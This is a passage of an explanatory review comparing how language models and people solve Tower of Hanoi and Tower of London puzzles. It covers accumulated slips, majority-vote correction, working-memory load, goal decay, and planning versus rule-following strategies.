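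Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the experiment removed the reasoning from their earlier turns. When solving a tower puzzle, a model writes one long text that may contain its own faulty drafts, and these could still cause further errors before it writes the final list.

Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, each standing for a number, and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These models all date from 2025. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is not the same as moving disks, but the results show that models with almost perfect accuracy on a single step can differ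 18-fold in how many steps they can complete accurately.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that Apple's models knew the right plan, since they followed it for many moves, but failed in executing it. Their own experiment shows that execution can fail even when the plan is supplied. But Apple's models had to come up with the plan for Tower of Hanoi themselves, so their planning may also have failed.

### A million moves without an error

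If slips are rare and mostly random, it should be possible to remove them by checking each move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports the most ambitious attempt. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call covered one move. The prompt contained the current arrangement, the previous move and the rule about the smallest disk, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting arrangement.

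For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins a vote with a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

At p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing the tower. Without voting, the chance would be 0.999^1,048,575, which is less than 10^-450. The system completed the tower without an error.

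Two findings bear directly on the constant-error account. The error rate on isolated moves hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, and the errors were mostly random. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. A few moves in the full solution were exceptions, including one that took 18 votes to settle. In the sample wrong answers for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one.

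The experiment shows that a model with a small error rate can follow the procedure to any length if a program catches its slips. But the model in this experiment did not have to find the method, remember the arrangement over many moves or work with a long text. Any of these demands could be the reason Claude's error rate seems to have risen with the height of the tower when it wrote the whole solution in one go. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models producing a few moves at a time still succeeded less often as the number of disks rose, so dividing up the work is not enough without the voting.

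Voting also fails when errors are not random. When Pushkin and Abbé asked o4-mini for one move of Checker Jumping at a time, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few, where a majority vote gives the wrong answer. With 11 checkers of each colour, voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76%. With 13, the rate was zero with or without voting. On the hardest steps, the model usually chose a correct move but then miscopied the board, leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour. Different models had trouble with different steps.

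A few such steps can cause a collapse that has little to do with either reasoning or the steady accumulation of slips. Pushkin and Abbé found no such steps on the Tower of Hanoi. The errors o4-mini made were rare and evenly spread, as the slip account predicts. But most were wrong choices of move rather than copying errors, even though the prompt contained the strategy.

### Length and difficulty in people

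Accumulated slips matter much less in the clinical tests because the solutions are short. At p = 0.99, a person would solve 98% of two-move problems and 95% of five-move problems. Slips at a steady rate of 1% cannot explain a much larger drop in someone's scores between the two.

A bigger flaw in move counts is that equally long problems can differ in difficulty, which is why Kaller and colleagues vary search depth and goal hierarchy at a fixed length. In other tests, length and depth can rise together. Tyburski and colleagues used eight problems of three to ten moves, and the number of moves that bring the player no closer to the goal rose with length, from none to six. A lower score on the later problems could come from the added length or the added depth.

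Apple's Tower of Hanoi puzzles have the same weakness. In a full transfer, no disk can reach its final place until the largest one has moved, and that first requires 2^(N−1) − 1 other moves. An eight-disk tower therefore has a search depth of 127 and a length of 255, and adding a disk roughly doubles both. A model that plans by looking ahead should find taller towers harder because of the depth. A model that applies a fixed rule to each position needs no search, so it should fail more often on taller towers only because of the length. Since depth and length always increase together, accuracy on full transfers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

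### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An experimenter can separate length, size and search depth by starting from other arrangements. For example, if the five largest disks of a ten-disk tower are already in place on the goal peg and the five smallest are stacked on another peg, the shortest solution is the same 31 moves as for an ordinary five-disk tower, but the model has twice as many disks to track. The experimenter can also choose pairs of arrangements with the same number of disks that are equally far apart but differ in search depth.

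| What changes | What stays the same | Prediction if slips at a steady rate are the only cause |
|---|---|---|
| Number of disks | Moves and search depth | No change in accuracy |
| Search depth | Disks and moves | No change in accuracy |
| Number of moves | Disks and search depth | Accuracy falls as p^M |

A fall in accuracy in the first comparison would show that extra disks make each move harder, but the cause could be having more disks to track. Only a fall in the second comparison would be evidence of a limit on planning, and the experimenter would still have to check that the deeper problems were not just less familiar from training.

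These experiments need more attempts than Apple made. If extra disks raised the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5% per move, accuracy on a 31-move problem would fall from 97% to 86%. An experimenter would probably miss that difference with 25 attempts of each kind, but would usually detect it with about 100 of each.

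## How much of the difficulty is working memory?

A solver may know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, make few careless slips and still fail because it loses track of the current arrangement of the disks, the subgoals it has put off, or its place in the sequence of moves. Psychologists have studied these memory demands since the 1970s, often by changing how much people have to remember while keeping the structure of the puzzle the same. Researchers have recently begun to do something similar with language models.

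### What a solver has to remember

A player who solves an eight-disk tower recursively has eight unfinished goals before making a single move. Disk 8 has to go to the goal peg, so disk 7 must first go to the spare peg, so disk 6 must first go to the goal peg, and so on down to disk 1. Psychologists call this list a goal stack, because the player adds each new goal on top and deals with the latest one first. An extra disk adds one goal to the stack and one piece to the board, while the number of moves roughly doubles. The memory load therefore grows slowly, but a solver with a sharp memory limit could still fail when one more disk pushes the load past that limit.

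Other methods need less memory. A player who uses the rule about the smallest disk has no subgoals to store. The prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* gives a different rule, based on counting. The solver writes the move number in binary, and the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, shows which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. That disk moves on moves 4, 12, 20 and so on, so move 12 is its second. The disk always travels round the pegs in the same direction, so the solver can also work out where it is and where it goes next.

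| Method | Current board | Pending subgoals | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive planning | Needed | Up to one per disk | Follows from the subgoals |
| Smallest-disk rule | Needed | None | Whether the smallest disk has just moved |
| Counting rule | Not needed | None | The move number |

A tower therefore has no fixed memory load. Two solvers with the same number of disks can have very different amounts to remember.

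### Monsters and globes

In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon wrote puzzles with exactly the same structure as the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, but about three monsters of different sizes holding globes of different sizes. In the "Monster Move" version, the monsters pass the globes to one another. In the "Monster Change" version, each monster keeps its globe but changes the globe's size.

| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
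|---|---|---|
| Disk | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Size of globe |
| Smallest disk | Largest globe | Largest monster |
| Moving a disk | Passing a globe to another monster | Changing the size of a monster's globe |

Every version of the puzzle has the same 27 states and the same legal moves between them, but people took about twice as long to solve Monster Change problems as Monster Move problems. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tested a wider range of versions, and the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the ordinary Tower of Hanoi with disks and pegs. The number of moves and the depth of the search were the same in every version, so neither can explain the difference.

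Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, attribute the difficulty to the number of things a player has to imagine when checking whether a move is legal. In one of the earlier experiments, people briefly saw single moves and judged whether the rules allowed them. They were fairly quick to compare two globes held by the same monster and slower when different monsters held them. Monster Change is harder still, because the player has to imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it with another.

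These differences in time per move were too small to explain the differences in total time, but the order in which people made their moves did explain them. People began with a long exploratory phase of slow moves that left them as far from the goal as at the start. Then they solved the puzzle in about a minute, whichever version they had. The last five moves followed a rhythm of long, short, long, short, short, as if people were planning two moves, making them, and planning two more. During the exploratory phase, they made such pairs of moves no more often than chance would predict.

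On this account, the rules take up so much memory at first that people cannot plan even two moves ahead. Once practice makes the rules automatic, people have room to plan. Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model based on this idea, with a working memory that holds about five items. At a load of five, each item has a 50% chance of being lost, and the risk rises steeply above that. They estimated that one of the Monster Change rules takes up five units by itself until the player learns it, which leaves no room for the globes.

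The psychologist John Anderson proposed instead that people could plan from the beginning, but find it too much effort compared with simply making moves that look helpful. Both explanations fit the two phases. If Kotovsky and Kushmerick are right, these people failed to plan because they lacked the working memory to do it, so a low score can reflect both limited memory and a failure to plan.

Reducing the memory load should then help most on the harder versions. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports an experiment in which people solved the three-disk tower and its Monster Change version either on paper or by moving the pieces on a screen. People who could move the pieces solved the Monster Change version in half the time. They had less to remember because the screen showed where the pieces were, although it may also have made the rules easier to understand.

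### Giving people something else to remember

Psychologists can also use up some of a person's working memory with a second task. Phillips, Wynn and colleagues (1999), in *The Role of Memory in the Tower of London Task*, did this with 36 healthy adults. Participants solved the Tower of London less well while doing a demanding verbal or visuospatial task. But they did better than usual during articulatory suppression, when they kept repeating something simple aloud and so could not rehearse words silently.

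This improvement counts against the idea that people hold the moves in mind as a list of words. Talking oneself through the problem may even be a poor way to solve it. The harm from the demanding tasks is harder to interpret, because these tasks compete for attention as well as storage. It shows that solving a tower puzzle requires some general mental resource, but not that people ran out of space to store the moves.

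In *Age, working memory and the Tower of London task*, Phillips, Gilhooly and colleagues (2003) had participants do a second task alongside the puzzle to target each part of working memory: articulatory suppression for the verbal store, tapping a pattern for the spatial store, and producing random sequences for the control of attention. Older adults relied more than younger ones on the verbal and spatial stores. The same test may therefore measure somewhat different abilities at different ages.

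Studies that compare individuals disagree more. In 1999, Welsh, Satterlee-Cartmell and Stine used tests of memory and inhibition to predict tower scores, and also found evidence that working memory contributes to the Tower of London. Other studies linked tower scores more closely to fluid intelligence or inhibition. When Phillips and colleagues compared British and Malaysian adults, they also gave them a memory test, in which people watched a series of digits and reported whether each one matched the digit two places earlier. Differences in scores on this test accounted for the effect of age on tower accuracy only among Malaysians with low or medium education.

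Some of this disagreement could arise because working memory affects performance only when people approach their limit. If a problem fits easily within everyone's working memory, people with greater capacity gain no advantage, and the correlation between capacity and performance will be weak. A clear correlation should appear only when the problem is hard enough, or people's spare capacity is small enough, that some of them reach their limit. A second task brings everyone closer to that limit, which may be why dual-task experiments show an effect of memory more consistently than correlational studies do.

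Having to remember more can also improve performance. Morgan and Patrick (2013), in *Paying the price works*, made it harder for people to look at the goal arrangement of a four-disk Tower of Hanoi. People then solved the puzzle more efficiently and coped better with interruptions. The researchers had expected this because a goal that is awkward to check encourages people to plan in their heads. A display that shows everything can therefore both reduce the load on memory and discourage planning, and a test score will reflect both effects.

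### Goals that fade

Older theories assumed that people store unfinished goals perfectly in a goal stack and return to each one as soon as the goal above it is complete. According to Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, Anderson and Douglass (2001) tested this assumption with 15-move Tower of Hanoi problems. People slowed down when they had to recall an earlier goal, and they were slower to recall older goals and more likely to forget them. A computer model without a perfect goal stack, in which goals fade like any other memory, closely reproduced these results.

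With taller towers, the player has to remember goals for longer. Before the first move, a recursive player sets the goal of moving the largest disk. The player reaches that goal at move 8 with four disks, but not until move 128 with eight. Each added disk adds only one goal to the stack but doubles the number of moves for which the player has to remember the oldest goal.

Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people just before the fourth move of six-move problems with five disks, showing them a mood checklist for six or 18 seconds. People took longer to make their next move after an interruption, and the delay was greater after the 18-second one. The screen showed the current and goal arrangements while they worked, so they mainly had to recover the plan.

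People also lost more time when the interruption was more complicated. Anderson and Douglass's model does not predict this, because its goals fade with time but do not interfere with one another. Altmann and Trafton's rival model does, because other goals can interfere with the one a person needs. So although the experiments consistently show that people lose goals, they leave some doubt about whether delay alone is the cause.

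The same process may explain some of the failures of patients with frontal damage. Goel, Pullara and Grafman (2001) simulated a person solving the Tower of Hanoi on a computer and reproduced patients' errors by weakening the simulation's memory. Goel and Grafman had earlier traced such errors to goal-subgoal conflicts. The two explanations are compatible, because a player who forgets why they took a disk off its goal peg will tend to put it back.

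The simulation shows that a weak memory is enough to produce these errors, but it does not rule out other causes. A simulation with weak inhibition might produce similar errors. In *A Computational Model of Tower of Hanoi Problem Solving*, Varma (2006) argued that new models had not kept up with the large amount of new data on healthy people, patients and brain activity, and tested a single model against all three.

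### A record of moves without a board

A language model has no close equivalent of a working memory that holds five items. Everything in its context window remains available, including the rules and every move it has written. But it has to work out the puzzle's current arrangement from the list of moves, like a chess player who has the written record of a game but no board.

In principle, a model can recover the arrangement just by finding the last mention of each disk, since each disk is wherever its latest move put it. The difficulty is that large disks move rarely. In an eight-disk solution, disk 7 first moves on move 64 and not again until move 192. To locate it just before move 192, the model has to use a line 128 moves back, or more than 1,000 tokens at ten tokens a move.

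A reasoning model can avoid this by writing down the board as it goes. Shojaee and colleagues print an example for a two-disk puzzle, in which the model lists the three moves and then works through the arrangement after each one. If a move and the resulting board take 40 tokens together, a ten-disk puzzle needs about 41,000 tokens, plus another 10,000 for the final list, which is still within the 64,000-token limit. A model that reasons this way doesn't have to remember the board, but it must copy the position of every unmoved disk correctly after each move.

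### Asking for a few moves at a time

Researchers can also give the model the current arrangement of disks as it works. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025. They asked for a fixed number of moves, showed the model the resulting arrangement, and asked for the next batch. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, roughly where accuracy had collapsed for the models Apple tested.

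The solver can choose the next move from the current board alone, without remembering earlier moves. Suppose disk 3 is on peg C, disk 2 on B and disk 1 on A, and all three have to end on C. Disk 3 is already there, so disk 2 has to join it. That requires disk 1 to be out of the way on A, which it is, so disk 2 goes to C. This takes at most one check per disk, but the solver has to work out its subgoals again at the start of every batch.

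Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the problem's structure, not the length of the output. Their evidence does not fully support the claim about structure, because accumulated errors could still have ruined an eight-disk attempt however the researchers divided the work. The result does suggest that keeping track of the disks over hundreds of moves was not the only obstacle.

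In a second experiment, two copies of Gemini took turns. Each saw the moves the other had just made and had to infer the arrangement from them. They performed much worse and began to struggle at four disks, which take only 15 moves. The errors do not fit a failure to keep track of the disks. In most attempts, the pair made no illegal moves and went back and forth between the same arrangements without reaching the goal. A solver that had lost track of the disks should eventually try to move one that is not on top. These models seem to have known well enough where the disks were but not how to progress toward the goal, much like people in the exploratory phase of a monster puzzle.

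The dialogue also introduced a coordination problem. Two solvers who each have a sensible plan can still undo each other's work, for instance by sending the small disks to different pegs. The two experiments therefore differ in both memory load and the need to coordinate.

### Letting the model act on the puzzle

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested models under conditions closer to those of a person using a touch screen. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated Tower of Hanoi, where the model moved one disk at a time and gave a written reason for each move. The program blocked illegal moves, returned the new arrangement and kept the full move history in the prompt. For comparison, the same models wrote out whole solutions in one go.

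Both models collapsed at smaller sizes in the simulated puzzle than when they wrote out the whole solution. If losing track of the board had caused the collapse, it should have come at larger sizes in the simulated puzzle. The models fell into loops, returning to arrangements they had already visited. With eight disks, when a model came back to an arrangement, it repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time.

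Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a player who moves at random. As the towers grew, the models' choices became less like either player's. The models therefore consistently favored certain moves rather than choosing at random, and on the larger towers they favored the wrong moves.

Claude and DeepSeek got stuck in loops, which is a striking difference from people as Kotovsky and Kushmerick describe them. Their computer model uses a separate, imperfect memory of recent moves to avoid loops. Claude and DeepSeek looped even though they had a perfect record of every move in front of them, so language models evidently don't always use the information in their text.

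Su and colleagues point out that writing a whole solution may allow a model to reproduce one from its training data, which is harder to do one move at a time. If so, the simulated puzzle reduced the load on memory but also removed a shortcut, and the two effects could have offset each other. The result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the study covers only two models, without their reasoning modes in the simulated puzzle, and ran each condition once. A difference of one disk could be chance.

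### The board, the place and the rule

Other experiments gave the model more than the board. Pushkin and Abbé also gave it a strategy and the number of the current step. The prompt in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* included the previous move, which is the only other information needed to apply the rule about the smallest disk. The table shows what the solver received in each experiment.

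| Experiment | Current board | Place in the sequence | Rule for the next move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, main test | No | No | No | Collapse from seven or eight disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, batches | Yes | No | No | Failure from about eight disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, dialogue | No | Latest moves | No | Trouble from four disks, with loops |
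| Su and colleagues | Yes | Full history | No | Earlier collapse than in one go, with loops |
| *A model of errors in transformers* | No | Move number, if the model counts | Yes | Accuracy falls with length |
| Pushkin and Abbé | Yes | Step number | Yes | At most 8% of single moves wrong, up to 12 disks |
| *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* | Yes | Previous move | Yes | Error rate on single moves hardly changes with disks |

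Giving models the board alone did not prevent failure in any of these experiments, while giving them both the board and a rule kept single moves fairly accurate. This is suggestive, but the experiments used different models and scoring. The rule also spares the model from both planning and remembering subgoals, so the table cannot show which of these was hard for the models.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) traces one failure move by move. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attempted a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves. It was correct up to move 22, made an illegal move at 23, and declared the puzzle solved at move 63. The length of the solution probably doesn't explain the failure, since 127 moves take only about 1,500 tokens at the researchers' estimate of 12 tokens per move.

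In the correct solution, move 23 belongs to the smallest disk, which can always go to either of the other pegs. An illegal move at that point means that the model chose the wrong disk or was mistaken about where a disk was. After move 63, the six smaller disks should all be on the spare peg, and the largest should not yet have moved. A solver that stops there has completed a subgoal but lost the larger goal it served, which is also the oldest goal on the stack. But the model may instead have been reciting the solution for six disks, and one trace from a small model is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

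### Separating memory from planning in a model

The comparison with human memory partly holds. People lose track of old goals, and a model may have trouble using a line it wrote long ago. Researchers could check this with the move lists they already have. If distance matters for models as it does for people, errors should be more common on moves that depend on a disk that hasn't moved for a long time, even after controlling for how far into the solution the move comes.

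The comparison fails in other respects. A model's context window holds thousands of moves, far more than a person's working memory can. Showing the pieces on a screen helped people with Monster Change, but showing the board did not help Claude or DeepSeek. In people, working memory both holds information and keeps it up to date. A model's text holds the information, but the model can still make mistakes when updating it.

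Giving the model back its own plan would separate the explanations better than giving it a rule. The researcher would first ask the model to write down its subgoals for an arrangement of disks, then ask for the moves one at a time under several conditions. After each answer, a program would put the disks where a correct move would have left them, so that one error did not affect the next question.

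| Added to the prompt before each move | A gain over the row above would point to |
|---|---|
| The moves so far | – |
| The current board | Trouble tracking the disks |
| The model's own unfinished subgoals | Trouble keeping hold of a plan |
| Correct subgoals from a solving program | Trouble making the plan |

The third condition is the most important because it gives the model only what it has already worked out, so an improvement there cannot come from the researcher doing the planning. If only the correct subgoals help, the model's plan was wrong from the start, and a better memory would not have fixed it.

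The researcher would need scrambled starting arrangements, so that the model could not rely on a familiar solution, and should add a control condition with irrelevant text of the same length. A version with monsters and globes would be a useful extra test. It needs the same plan as the three-disk tower, so a model that solves the tower but fails with the monsters has some difficulty other than finding a five- or seven-move solution. That difficulty could be the load the rules place on working memory, as in people, or the model may have seen far fewer monster problems than tower problems in training.

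## Can people solve a tower without planning?

In 1975, Herbert Simon described several strategies that solve the Tower of Hanoi but require very different amounts of memory and foresight. At least one requires no planning, so a correct solution alone shows little about how the solver reached it, as Altmann and Trafton note in *Memory for goals* (2002).

### Simon's strategies

Goal recursion is the recursive method described earlier, in which the solver first builds a tower of the smaller disks on the spare peg so that the largest disk can move. *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task* (Welsh and Huizinga, 2005) reports Simon's observation that such a solver doesn't need to keep checking the board and only has to know which goal in the stack comes next. Of Simon's strategies, this is the closest to planning, because the solver works out where the smaller disks must go before making the first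 move.

A solver who uses a perceptual strategy looks at the board instead. In *Adaptive Selection of Problem Solving Strategies*, Fum and Del Missier describe the simplest version as a loop. The solver finds the largest disk that is not yet in place, clears any smaller disks off it and off the goal peg, moves the disk to the goal peg, and repeats with the next largest.

This leaves open where the smaller disks should go. Suppose three disks are on peg A and the goal is peg C. Disk 3 has to be placed first, but disks 1 and 2 are on top of it. If the solver moves disk 1 to B, disk 2 can only go to C, where it blocks disk 3 again. The whole solution then takes at least nine moves instead of seven. Clearing one peg can repeatedly block the other, so Fum and Del Missier added a list of subgoals to their computer version to stop it from looping.

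Simon also described a more sophisticated perceptual strategy. According to Welsh and Huizinga, it is closer to goal recursion but leaves out building the smaller tower on the spare peg, so the solver often has to guess between two legal moves.

People can also solve a tower without using goals. They can learn all the moves by rote, which *Models of Problem Solving* (Goldwater, 2010) lists among Simon's four classes of strategy, or memorise a pattern that generates the moves.

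| Strategy | What the solver must remember | How far ahead the solver looks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal recursion | The stack of unfinished goals | To the move of the largest disk, by way of subgoals |
| Perceptual | The disk to free, and any subgoals for clearing its way | To the next disk that has to reach its place |
| Move pattern | The direction of the smallest disk, and whether it has just moved | Not at all |
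| Rote learning | Every move, and the current place in the list | Not at all |

### A perfect score from two rules

Under the two rules given earlier, the solver moves the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction on odd-numbered moves, and makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk on even-numbered ones. For three disks going from A to C, the smallest disk travels in the order A, C, B, A.

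| Move | Disk | From | To | Why the solver has no choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | C | C is next in the cycle |
| 2 | 2 | A | B | Disk 2 cannot go on disk 1, which is on C |
| 3 | 1 | C | B | B is next in the cycle |
| 4 | 3 | A | C | Disk 3 cannot go on disk 1, which is on B |
| 5 | 1 | B | A | A is next in the cycle |
| 6 | 2 | B | C | Disk 2 cannot go on disk 1, and disk 3 cannot go on either |
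| 7 | 1 | A | C | C is next in the cycle |

The second rule works for a tower of any height. No disk can go on top of the smallest one, so a larger disk can only move between the other two pegs. If both pegs hold disks, only the smaller of the two top disks can move, onto the larger. If one of them is empty, only the top disk on the other can move.

The solver never considers what a move will lead to. The score is perfect, and the solver has planned nothing.

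The solver only has to get the direction right. A solver whose first move is from A to B will have the tower on peg B after seven moves, and can bring it to C after 14 by repeating the pattern in the same direction. Shojaee and colleagues would have accepted this solution, but an examiner who requires the minimum number of moves would not.

The pattern works from a full tower or from an arrangement along its route, but not from every arrangement. In any shortest solution, the smallest disk moves every second turn, because moving the same disk twice in a row wastes a move, but it may have to change direction. In the two-disk problem used earlier to show a goal-subgoal conflict, disk 1 has to move from C to B and then back to C, but the pattern would move it from B to A.

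### What people do

Beginners have habits that resemble the move pattern. In 1979, Yuichiro Anzai and Simon analysed what one learner said aloud during four attempts at the five-disk tower. Goldwater writes that the learner showed little sign of a strategy at first, but avoided moving the same disk twice in a row and never moved the smallest disk back to the peg it had just left. By the third attempt, she was setting subgoals for individual disks, and by the fourth, for whole pyramids.

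A solver who started from a full tower and never broke those two early habits would follow the move pattern exactly, except that the pattern would not settle the direction of the first move. A beginner who kept both habits and chose that direction at random would solve the puzzle in the fewest possible moves half the time, and otherwise build the tower on the wrong peg. The beginner could do this without understanding anything about the puzzle's structure.

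Real solvers are less consistent. Fum and Del Missier gave students eight four-disk problems, each solvable in a minimum of 15 moves, and analysed the results of 31 students. They asked one group to use as few moves as possible and the other to finish as quickly as possible. They estimated that the first group followed the two habits in 93% of the cases where the habits applied, and the second group in 90%. But most of the problems had scattered disks at the start, the end or both, so the habits alone would not have solved them.

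| | Asked for few moves | Asked for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before the first move | 14.8 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Average extra moves | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| Solutions with the minimum number of moves | 12% | 5% |

People who were told to save moves thought four times as long before starting, so how much people plan in a tower task probably depends on the instructions as well as the puzzle. Even so, they rarely found a shortest solution.

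Fum and Del Missier then compared several simulated strategies with the students' errors. The simple perceptual strategy fitted the accuracy group on all eight trials. The best fit for the speed group was a strategy in which the solver looks only a little way ahead and, if just the two smallest disks are in the way, shifts them at once as a familiar routine. The comparison used only the number of extra moves and about 15 people per group, so it cannot exclude other strategies. But neither best-fitting strategy involves working out a whole solution in advance.

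Welsh and Huizinga gave 81 students 60 four-disk problems, allowing one attempt at each and giving credit only for solutions that used the minimum number of moves. They then showed each student a 15-move problem and asked how to solve it. About 80% mentioned moving the largest disk to its place first, and about 80% mentioned getting the smaller disks out of the way. Only 45% mentioned building a smaller tower on the spare peg, and 32% described the complete recursive strategy.

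Students who described more of the strategy did only slightly better, solving 46 problems on average, compared with 40 for those who mentioned at most two of its four parts. So most students who could not describe the recursive strategy still found the shortest solution to many problems. They may have known more than they could say. The interview also came after a long practice session, so it does not show what they knew at the start.

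People do not seem to be using the move pattern either. Welsh and Huizinga cite studies in which errors and long pauses were most common just after the largest remaining disk had reached its place. That is when a solver who works through goals has to set a new one, whereas for a solver who follows the pattern, the next move is as automatic as any other. The timing suggests that people plan in stages, or at least stop to look for the next disk.

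### Practice and amnesia

Practice changes what a tower task measures, because a solver who has seen a problem before may remember the answer. Welsh and Huizinga reduced this risk by using many different problems. The students who received them in random order still became more accurate during the session. Those who later described more of the strategy were already more accurate in the first 15 problems, and they improved at a similar rate to the others.

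In an earlier experiment that Welsh and Huizinga describe, people who were taught a form of the recursive strategy scored higher than a control group. A third group, which explored the puzzle without instruction, did just as well as the taught group but could explain less of the strategy. Some of what people learn from tower puzzles is evidently a skill they cannot fully put into words.

Psychologists have used patients with amnesia to test this idea. The best known, H.M., could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes. In the 1980s, Neal Cohen and colleagues reported that amnesic patients improved at the Tower of Hanoi over repeated sessions, even though they did not remember seeing it before. Many researchers concluded that people can learn the puzzle through procedural memory, which stores skills such as riding a bicycle.

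Later work cast doubt on this. In *The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia*, Winter, Broman and colleagues (2001) studied MS, a patient with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events. MS learned poorly over daily sessions but later solved the puzzle with a declarative strategy, one based on knowledge a person can consciously recall and state. According to Welsh and Huizinga, Winter and colleagues concluded from two amnesic patients that the Tower of Hanoi may not be a pure test of procedural learning.

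Part of the dispute comes from scoring. Studies of procedural learning usually repeat one problem and count the moves. Welsh and Huizinga point out that a person may at first need more than 50 moves for a 15-move problem, then improve steadily without ever finding the shortest solution. Someone could improve that much just by reversing fewer moves, so a patient who improves has not necessarily learned the recursive strategy. A patient could also work out the strategy within one session, without remembering earlier ones.

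Neither finding shows that amnesic patients solve towers without planning. H.M.'s short-term memory was intact, so he could have planned during an attempt and forgotten the plan afterwards. The studies are better evidence about how people store what they learn from the puzzle than about how they choose their moves.

### Planning before the first move and between moves

An examiner can ask people to plan before they move. Ward and Allport (1997), in *Planning and Problem-solving Using the Five-disc Tower of London Task*, told healthy adults to prepare a complete solution and then carry it out as fast as possible. They measured difficulty by counting subgoal moves, which are necessary moves that do not put a disc in its final place. They treated consecutive subgoal moves between the same two pegs as one chunk. For example, if a player has to move a yellow disc and then a green one off the left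 peg to uncover a blue one, the two moves form one chunk when both discs must go to the middle peg, but two chunks when the yellow disc must go to the middle peg and the green one to the right peg.

Errors and preparation time both rose with the number of chunks, and preparation also took longer when there were more competing options at critical steps. In a version where people planned as they went, the timing of their moves suggested that the main difficulty was choosing between options at each step. So people do prepare solutions in advance when told to, but the hardest part of planning may be making a series of local choices rather than holding a long sequence in mind.

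Brancaccio and colleagues used people's moves alone to compare a model in which people plan before the first move with one in which they plan along the way. Suppose a child cannot solve a certain three-move problem, but could solve what remains after a correct first move. In the pre-planning model, the chance of a correct move depends on whether the child can solve the original problem, so the child guesses all three moves. In the interim-planning model, it depends on whether the child can solve the problem from the current position, so the child guesses only the first move.

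If a guess is right 30% of the time and a move the child has mastered is right 95% of the time, the pre-planning model predicts success in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 3% of attempts, while the interim-planning model predicts 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 27%. The models predict nearly the same results for a player who can solve the whole problem, so the evidence for choosing between them comes mainly from people working at the edge of their ability.

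Brancaccio and colleagues fitted both models to data from 1,053 people who attempted Tower of London problems with one to five moves. They also recorded how people who solved the problems divided their time. The table gives the shares for five-move problems. Solvers spent the remaining time moving the beads.

| Age | People | Fit of the models | Time before the first move | Thinking time between moves |
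|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 | 269 | Only interim planning fitted | 35% | 34% |
| 9–13 | 343 | Both fitted, pre-planning better | – | – |
| 14–57 | 441 | Both fitted, pre-planning better | 52% | 21% |

The result for ages 9–13 depends on excluding one child's unusual set of answers, since neither model fitted with it included. The contrast between the youngest and oldest groups is clearer, and the times support it. But the oldest group still spent a fifth of their time thinking between moves, and the interim-planning model also fitted them adequately. They seem to plan more at the start than young children do, though not necessarily everything.

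The term "interim planning" may also overstate how much the youngest children plan. The model requires only that children become more accurate once they reach a position from which they can finish. A child who looks no further than the next bead but recognises an easy finish when it appears could produce the same pattern.

### A robot controller that doesn't look ahead

*No Plan, Yet Human* (Migacev, Mengers et al., 2026) tests whether a program that never simulates future moves can predict which Tower of London problems people find hard. The program uses AICON, a framework developed to control robots that handle objects. At each step, it calculates how strongly each possible move would bring the board closer to the goal, directly or by clearing the way for another bead, and makes the move with the strongest effect. The effect weakens as the chain of preparatory moves gets longer, so the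 program has more trouble with problems that need many such moves.

The researchers compared AICON with existing results from 155 healthy people, 51 patients with Parkinson's disease, 60 stroke patients and 29 people with mild cognitive impairment, all of whom had attempted the same 24 problems. For each group, they ranked the problems by success rate and by the number of extra moves in successful attempts. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well AICON's extra moves reproduced each ranking. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of problems and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

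AICON has two adjustable settings. Migacev and colleagues tuned these on 22 problems and checked whether the program ranked the remaining two correctly by difficulty, repeating this for 120 of the 276 possible pairs. They mainly compared AICON with a breadth-first search from both the start and the goal, using the number of arrangements visited before the two halves meet as the measure of difficulty. They also tested predictions from a one-way search and from the minimum number of moves.

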